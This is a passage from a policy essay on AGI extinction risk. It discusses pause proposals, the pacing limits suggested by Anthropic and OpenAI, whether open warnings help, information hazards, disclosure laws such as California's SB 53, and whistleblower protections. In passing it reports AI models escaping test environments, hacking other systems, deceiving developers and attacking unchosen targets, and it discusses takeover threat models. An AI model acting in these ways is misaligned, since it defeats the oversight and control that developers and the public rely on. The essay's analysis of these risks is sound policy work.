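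| Bad rules or too much power | Companies tick boxes while the danger remains; enforcement becomes totalitarian; a short pause becomes permanent | Agree in advance what would end the ban, and limit the inspectors' powers |
| Danger builds up | A recession increases conflict; other dangers last longer; chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | Restrict chips and research as well as training |
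| Backlash | States compete harder; some campaigners turn violent; companies play down the risk | States and companies are racing already |

Most of these failures would leave people alive to try again. The ones that matter most for extinction risk are those that make AGI itself more dangerous, such as secret projects and a sudden leap in capabilities after the pause. Totalitarian enforcement, which Max More also fears, could be permanent too.

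Countries might cheat on an agreement to pause AGI development. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. But Gan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic nuclear arms, and that nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases the parties could check whether others were complying. Large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but Bostrom warns that a long pause might last until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

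Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months doesn't reduce the risk much if the safety work takes years.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, America would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This order seems better than Amodei's, because America would find out whether China would continue before treating that as a reason to go on. If China did continue, America would have lost part of its lead, but that loss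 is small for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone.

### Where Anthropic stood in December 2026

Anthropic now wants to slow down but not stop. Amodei argued in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Lotz reports that by the end of November the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

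Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait would postpone major milestones by about two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These are rough estimates from a forecasting model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities would provide an extra year, and that even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

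Anthropic's newest statement on slowing down is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. It responds to a November proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for "common limits" on development. Developers would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. This loss falls as models improve.

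Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better versions of itself with nobody in control. He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

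*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is concerned companies would try to get more out of that second stage, which has alignment problems of its own, and use the time to find better training methods. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, so a naive comparison makes them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be useful but weaker than other proposals, partly because companies could game it.

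The two companies disagree about how to slow down together, but both are proposing shared limits in public, so neither can easily argue that the other will race whatever happens. That argument is stronger when it is made about a Chinese developer that has agreed to nothing, but no one will know whether China would refuse a joint pause until the United States offers one.

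## Does open talk about extinction do more good than harm?

No government will propose a joint pause over a danger it hasn't heard of or doesn't believe in, and citizens can't accept or refuse a risk that nobody has described to them. Yet some people who think AGI could kill everyone avoid saying so in public because they expect speaking openly to do more harm than good.

### The case for speaking plainly

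In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) attack the reasoning of many people in AI safety they had heard from, who thought that stopping AGI development would be best but wouldn't happen. These people therefore campaigned for something more modest and kept quiet about what they really wanted, so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every statement is true.

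Leahy and Alfour also think staying quiet fails as a tactic, because each person who does so makes it harder for the next one to speak. When they argued for stopping development, people told them that they were a minority and that most of the field accepted responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep building more capable models with promised safeguards. Leahy and Alfour believed that many supporters of those policies privately agreed with them.

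They accused Paul Christiano by name of the "loudest silence". He answered that he had never hidden his views and often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly. Three years later he warned a Toronto audience about an AI takeover, which at least shows he is willing to say such things in public.

Several readers objected to the word "lying". One takes iron supplements and doesn't mention it, so people believe something false about him, but nobody would call him a liar. Another pointed out that a person can campaign for a minimum wage of $15 while preferring $20, and is dishonest only if he conceals the preference elsewhere. The essay's follow-up, *On lies and liars*, describes a critic's argument that courts make witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" because leaving things out isn't lying. The critic may be right about the word, but courts ask for the whole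 truth because a lot depends on the answer, and that applies to extinction too.

Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, thought many of them talked about AI-designed bioweapons even though they worried more about an AI takeover. He didn't count this as lying unless someone asked them directly and got a misleading answer. Oliver Habryka offered a possible example from a Senate hearing, where a senator asked Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed. Matheny began with "I don't know" before turning to tests and audits. Habryka thought the answer didn't reflect Matheny's real beliefs. It may have been sincere, since nobody knows the risk, but it is as consistent with a risk of 0.1% as with one of 50%, and a senator deciding whether to act needs to know which is closer.

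Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that plain speech also works better, partly because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could start within three years.

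Soares's other evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Five of the seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement praised the book strongly, and one gave it qualified praise, though praising a book is much easier than voting for a ban. Soares also admits that most elected officials, and most people who work in AI, declined to comment.

Soares disagrees with a friend about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares had wanted tougher rules and an open mention of extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors, and cites remarks by J. D. Vance and Senator Ted Cruz. Neither man had a vote on a Californian bill, so their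 remarks are weak evidence of why it failed. Soares concedes that he and his friend could each read the episode as support for what they already believed.

### Could warnings speed up the race?

A government warned that AI could kill everyone may conclude that AI could also defeat an enemy, and that it has to build it first. Shortly after Vance read the scenario *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, while Soares was pleased that Vance was engaging with the real issue. Both reactions make sense, because Vance had understood the danger and still saw a reason to race.

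This argument for silence was stronger before OpenAI's founders, among others, responded to the danger by starting their own companies. By now every large government knows that AI matters, but officials may not have understood that even the winner of the race could lose control of its AI. In the game between two states described earlier, the states pause only if they think such a catastrophe is much worse than losing the race, so a warning that makes this clear could slow the race.

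### Will people stop listening?

Advocates who sound foolish can also harm others who share their cause. Tyre describes newcomers who arrive in Washington, propose a licensing system for AI and reveal that they don't know how Congress works. The staff they meet are polite but laugh about it afterwards. When an established think tank proposes something similar six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools. Tyre thinks this effect is real, but he also thinks fear of it makes everyone say the same cautious things. He suspects talk of extinction would sound much less strange if fifty people from well-known institutions discussed the risk openly.

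The public was less dismissive than many campaigners feared. In April 2023, a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults found that 46% were concerned about extinction from AI. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* concluded that perhaps its staff needed to worry less about sounding like "sci fi".

A speaker may also lose credibility if the disaster doesn't come, even if they were right about the odds. If someone correctly says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen and the warning will look silly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price quotes a comparison with emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. The comparison is fair, but patients forgive false alarms partly because doctors tell them the pain is probably harmless.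 People who warn about AI can earn the same forgiveness if they give a probability and a period, but they can't expect it if they announce that everyone will be dead by 2030.

### Hatred and violence

A person who believes a company is about to kill everyone might regard violence against its staff as self-defence. No study seems to have measured how often warnings have this effect, but they can make a dispute personal. In 2010, Goertzel's critics compared his work to the Holocaust. In October 2023, the campaign group Control AI, directed by Andrea Miotti, sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano giving his estimates of the danger. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, saw this as an attack on Christiano. Habryka thought the campaign was mostly using him as a respectable source for an estimate.

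Campaigners can lower the risk of violence by condemning it and by criticising decisions and policies rather than singling out individuals. Violence against one company would also do little to stop the others. Soares says he wants people to be courageous in what they say, not in their tone, and that arrogance can cause a backlash. The possibility that a few people will react violently is a serious reason to choose words carefully, but not to leave eight billion people uninformed about a danger to their lives.

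### The one-sentence statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability or policy proposal, so people building AGI and people who wanted to ban it could both sign.

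The public mostly agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found 59% in favour and 26% against. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. A YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that July found 70% in favour, but only about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed.

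The journal *Nature* made a related complaint in an editorial that year, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and calling the warnings "fearmongering narratives". Price replied that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that the editors would need to be extremely confident to dismiss a danger of this size. He is right about the burden of proof, but attention and money are limited, so the editors' worry about distraction is worth testing.

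### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

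Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

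This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals forget about bias or job losses. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't settle whether ministers, regulators and funders neglect those problems. A minister who is equally worried about two problems may only have time to pursue a bill on one of them.

### Are the warnings advertising?

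When the head of an AI company says its product might end the world, investors also hear that the product is extraordinarily powerful. *Nature*'s editors wrote that this image of power encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The news site Flux asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing the harm it is doing now.

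It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies exaggerate the risk to help sell their products, and a company that gives warnings but opposes any rule that would bind it deserves that suspicion. But a sales motive can't explain why scientists with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Executives' warnings have also helped the people who want to restrain them. One critic of Leahy and Alfour pointed out that campaigners constantly quote company heads, and would have had a much harder time if those heads had called the risk science fiction. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, which anyone should do with a claim about extinction.

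### What changes people's minds?

The Harvard event where Soares spoke in March 2026 is a rare case in which someone measured an audience's views before and after a frank talk about extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

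| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. There was no comparison group or later follow-up, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Most of the audience had come because the subject already interested them, so we can't tell how the wider public would react.

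The people who knew least changed their views the most and gained the most confidence. An hour with one persuasive speaker can therefore make newcomers more confident without making them better judges of the risk. That's a reason to let them also hear someone who argues the other side well.

The texts Severin Field showed AI researchers, by contrast, hardly changed their views. His respondents found a sober passage by Stuart Russell slightly more convincing than a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but the difference was too small to rely on.

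Critics often say that describing AI in human terms spreads needless fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had Americans read seven or eight pages about AI in one of two versions. The version in human terms said, for example, that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and afterwards had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether they also became more worried about losing control of AI, the danger most relevant to extinction. In this experiment, the subject of the articles affected people's opinions more than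 the use of human terms did, at least immediately after reading.

Changing people's opinions is easier than getting them to act. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial the following month in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives, but can easily picture losing a job.

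Other results are more encouraging for people who want to talk openly about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that "replacement" and "extinction" were the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The institute campaigns for a ban. Its result is consistent with the British trial, because someone can think extinction is the best reason to stop and still not join a march. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that one story worked with both conservatives and liberals in American focus groups. The story begins with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turns to future catastrophe.

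Campaigners can use that order honestly if they believe every part of it. If they leave out the last part because it tests badly, they repeat the silence that Leahy and Alfour criticised. These trials measure which message persuades people to act, not what people are entitled to know. I think the evidence favours candour on the whole, because the feared distraction hasn't shown up in experiments and most of the other dangers depend on how people give the warning. Of the dangers, I would worry most about the effect on the race.

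### Taboos, cults and loaded words

People who would accept the risk also complain about a lack of candour. One reader who welcomed Bostrom's paper on launching superintelligence wrote on LessWrong that it broke a taboo there by admitting that a pause could lead to the deaths of billions of people now alive by delaying medicine. Another reader replied that people on the site fear for their own parents and children as much as anyone, and called Bostrom's case unserious. The first reader objected that this critic was attacking only the simplest model in the paper. The critic apologised for giving that impression and restated the objection as the one discussed earlier, about longer lives without AGI, which is among the best criticisms of the paper.

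The exchange suggests that people on LessWrong can argue for accepting the risk and get a serious hearing. It doesn't disprove the existence of a taboo, since people who feared for their friendships or jobs would have stayed out of the discussion.

People who warn of extinction face ridicule. Price cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". When Emma Hoes announced her experiments, she said they showed that people care more about current threats than about "sci-fi doom", a label that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls inappropriate. Field thinks public debate often caricatures the concern as killer robots from the *Terminator* films.

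The religious comparison reflects a sensible worry. People who mix mainly with one another can come to believe almost anything, and some of those who warn of extinction do belong to a close-knit circle. But most of the thousands of researchers who gave a median estimate of 5% don't. Price also recalls that a NASA official said he was "appalled" when engineers advised against launching *Challenger*, but the official's reaction had no bearing on whether the seals would hold in the cold.

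Both sides also use loaded words against each other. Leahy and Alfour call silence "lying for personal gain", though several of the people they accuse want influence so they can prevent a disaster. Andreessen calls delay a form of murder. Neyman proposed a rule against accusing anyone of bad faith without very strong evidence, because once you treat a person's words as a calculated move, you can no longer learn anything from them.

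### One number for doom

A single p(doom) leaves out more than the difference between extinction and loss of control. In a 2023 comment on Leahy and Alfour's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave four numbers, which he said he hadn't thought through carefully.

| Condition | Greenblatt's p(doom) |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| An American executive order pauses the scaling of AI in 2024 | 25% |
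| A good regulator with the power to require safety arguments, set up by law in 2024 | 5% |
| A strong international pause on all AI progress, including hardware, for ten years or more | 3% |

Greenblatt could honestly have told one audience 35% and another 5%, and the first might have thought the situation hopeless while the second thought it under control. The table also doesn't show how much each policy would achieve by itself. As Greenblatt noted, a world that agreed on a long pause would probably be doing other things well too, which accounts for part of the lower number.

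### Some working rules

These disputes suggest a few habits that would help people on either side.

- Say whose welfare a conclusion counts, and say it in the same sentence. Otherwise people can quote the conclusion without the condition, as they can with the opening of Bostrom's abstract.
- Keep "possible", "likely" and "unacceptable" apart. Had Anna Salamon told Goertzel's class at the start that even a small chance was too high, the two could have argued about how small it needed to be.
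- Give the event, the period and the assumptions along with any probability. "A 10% chance of human extinction by 2050 if there are no new laws" is something another person can dispute.
- When campaigning for a compromise, say what you would prefer. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay suggested that organisations publish both their ideal policy and the one they are currently pushing for.
- Answer the argument before discussing the motive. An executive who profits from AI may be right that it is safe, and one who profits from sounding important may be right that it isn't.

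## What should developers publish, and what may their staff say?

People outside the AI companies can hardly estimate the probability of disaster, or dispute someone else's estimate, without knowing a good deal about systems that only the companies can examine. Developers could disclose their research (code, trained models and methods) and their view of the danger (how likely they think a catastrophe is, and why). It is consistent to want the research kept secret and the danger fully disclosed. Publishing a training method might help a careless rival build AGI sooner, but admitting that the risk is 10% gives the rival almost nothing to build with.

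### More eyes or a shorter lead

Goertzel's OpenCog project was open-source, so anyone could read, copy and change its code. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that this was probably safer. Programmers have a saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", because a fault that one person misses will be obvious to someone else. Outside theorists can also check a published design for flaws. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, and doubted that secrecy would keep AGI in good hands. Someone could subvert a secretive group's leaders, take its work by force or persuade a member to defect.

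They admitted that terrorists might copy an open project, but said that a lot of dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorists rarely use it, apparently because few of them can turn published science into working technology. That is less reassuring now, since a capable AI could supply the missing skill. A well-meaning team could also cause extinction by accident if it copied an open AGI and skipped the safety work.

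The argument that more eyeballs find more bugs is also weaker for current AI systems than for ordinary software. Nobody can read a neural network's goals from its billions of numbers the way programmers read code line by line, so outsiders mostly have to test how it behaves. Flaws are also harder to fix after release than ordinary software bugs, because nobody can recall a published model once people have copied it.

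Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes the main danger of openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front. Bostrom supposes that making a finished AI safe takes another six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still launch first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or fall behind someone who skips it. A short lead also rules out safety measures that make the system much slower.

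Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each leading team independently has a 10% chance of being willing to launch without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is about 27% with three teams (1 − 0.9³) and 88% with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). The 10% is invented, but the chance rises with the number of teams for any figure between 0 and 100%.

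Bostrom agreed that outsiders are useful. Developers soon find out if a system doesn't work, but can easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so outsiders probably help more with safety than with performance. He was less impressed by the hope, which Goertzel shares, that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs that different teams build from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

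His verdict depends on what developers share.

| What developers share | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Code and scientific methods | Useful in the near term, but dangerous near the end of a race because it shortens the lead |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if this doesn't reveal too much else |
| What their systems can do, and what they expect next | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
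| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because rivals who trust one another have less reason to rush |

He also suggested that a developer could start open and become secretive later, since anything it publishes long before AGI will have spread by then anyway. But a policy of openness is a weak promise to share AGI if the developer can drop it, as OpenAI did. When OpenAI was founded, Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. By 2018, OpenAI said in its charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety, and outsiders could not tell which reason mattered more.

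### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Bostrom (2011) uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed, like the genome of a lethal virus, or just an idea, like using fission to make a bomb. Even discussing public facts can be hazardous if it shows an enemy which ones are worth pursuing.

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, took this worry further than most. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its results would stay internal unless there was a specific reason to release them. He feared that a better understanding of how to control AI might also show people how to build it. Some safety ideas don't carry this risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks rounding errors in a calculation but can't make a computer faster. But probability theory helped researchers invent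 programs that recognise images, and Soares couldn't predict which kind of idea MIRI would produce.

His other reasons had more to do with how research gets done. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings because they didn't have to work out how every idea might be misused before mentioning it. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time and seemed to do outsiders little good. But Soares expected substantial drawbacks: less feedback, fewer collaborators, and more trouble recruiting staff and raising money.

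Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Any fundraising problems seem to have been manageable, since donors gave more than $6 million that year. It is much harder to say whether outside critics would have found the research problem sooner, partly because outsiders still can't examine most of the work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had welcomed MIRI's policy as a source of data on what happens when a group stops publishing. But we can learn very little from a single failed project with no open version to compare it with.

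MIRI never applied this secrecy to the danger itself. Soares and Yudkowsky now warn about extinction as loudly as anyone.

### What would outsiders need to know?

Outsiders would first need a developer's own estimate of extinction risk, separate from its estimate of loss of control, to judge whether the risk is tolerable. It would also help to know how much the staff disagree, because a company could report an official figure of 5% whether everyone there says 5% or half the safety team says 1% and the other half says 9%.

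They would also need the evidence, including tests the system failed and weaknesses in the safeguards. They would need to hear about incidents, such as a model deceiving its developers or escaping its test environment, because these can show that the estimate is too low. Finally, they would need to know at what level of risk the developer would stop. A promise to keep the risk "low" is too vague to check, but if a company says it will stop at 1% and then estimates 2% for its next model, anyone can see the conflict.

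### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most detailed American law on this. It is less strict than SB 1047, the bill that Soares and his friend disagreed about, which was introduced two years earlier. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control.

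The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice described earlier sets out the details.

| What outsiders need | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's estimate | Public summary of its risk assessments; no probability required | Report to the EU's AI Office, in numbers or words |
| The evidence | Public summary, which the developer may redact | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to deal with the risk |
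| Incidents | Confidential report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| When it would stop | Published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the developer chooses | Risk tiers, which the developer chooses |

Neither government requires a company to tell the public how likely it thinks extinction is. California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company whose own assessment found a serious danger would therefore take a legal risk by calling it negligible. But the penalty is small. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any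 company above the $500 million threshold.

Developers must assess the risk from models they use internally, but the same amendments made these assessments confidential. Only the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, normally every three months. Internal use is the stage that matters most for extinction, because an AGI could escape from the company that built it before any customer used it, but the public may learn less about this stage than about any other.

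The definition of an incident in California's law is also narrow. Losing control of a model or having it stolen counts only if someone is killed or injured. Deception can count without any injury, but only if, outside a test designed to provoke it, the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have had no duty under this law to report that its agents had attacked targets nobody had chosen. The European Code is stricter about theft, and gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach such as a stolen model.

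The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another weakness because it measures the computing power used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more dangerous models without crossing it.

These laws are modest partly because stricter ones failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that most of the state measures that passed resembled what companies already did. New York's version, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

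Congress may replace some of these state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, with rules on transparency, incidents, whistleblowers and independent checks. The draft would also block state laws specifically on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but thinks the ban on state laws would make it harmful on balance as written.

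### The letter from inside the companies

If a company says less than it should, its employees may be the only people who know. In May 2024 the news site Vox described an agreement that OpenAI had been giving to departing employees (quoted in Willison, 2024). It forbade them ever to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

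Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he hadn't known about the provision and should have. On 23 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was dropping the terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

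On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. The signatories listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and wrote that companies know a great deal about the risks but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous AI was usually legal.

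The letter made four demands, and companies and governments have met them only in part.

| Demand | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risk, and no financial retaliation | Largely met at OpenAI, apart from mutual agreements |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met: California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel |
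| A culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets | No general legal duty, and hard for outsiders to check |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Not met in California; partly met in the EU |

Under California's law, a protected employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The company may not punish her or use a contract to stop her. But this law protects her only if she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over her or the problem, not if she goes to a journalist. It also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors.

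European law is broader about who may speak and to whom. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff, and protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive protects reports of broken rules, so an employee who thinks a fully compliant model might still kill everyone is less clearly protected.

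### Staff and critics since the letter

Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, soon wrote to Altman about the lifelong ban on criticism. Trahan later co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act. The Republican senator Grassley also wrote to OpenAI, after reports that whistleblowers had complained to the financial regulator about its agreements.

In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than twenty other experts in asking two state attorneys general to keep the company under the control of its non-profit parent, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. The next month, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. It had been talking to both attorneys general, so the letter may have played only a small part in the decision. In June, Nolan (2025) reported on "The OpenAI Files", a collection by two watchdog groups that uses legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts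 to question the company's leadership and its commitment to safety.

One of those groups, the Midas Project, was among several non-profits that OpenAI subpoenaed later that year, NBC News reported. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk and wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode had campaigned for SB 53, said the company had demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court. A company may reasonably ask who is funding its opponents in a lawsuit, but employees will be less likely to talk to campaigners if the company might obtain the messages. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

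Employees seemed to find it easier to speak up by 2026. More than 1,100 signed the July letter on pacing AI, whereas no current OpenAI employee had been willing to sign the 2024 letter by name. But the July letter is a weak test of their freedom to speak, because Amodei signed it too, and it is easier to warn about AI in general than to say that your own employer's safety case is bad.

Outsiders may also learn little from a resignation. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led a safety research team, and warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He mentioned several crises besides AI and described pressure to set aside what matters most, but gave readers little they could check.

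### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. If they explained exactly how they guard a model, they would help thieves steal it. If they published every test of whether a model can help design a virus, they might reveal part of how to design one. A company that had to reveal its training methods could also lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is Bostrom's objection to open research.

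None of these reasons justifies hiding the developer's estimate of the risk, the level of risk at which it would stop, or the fact that an incident happened. Drug companies keep manufacturing methods secret, but they still have to report deaths in clinical trials to regulators and warn patients about serious side effects. The case for disclosure is stronger with AGI because people can't refuse the risk from AGI the way a patient can refuse a drug.

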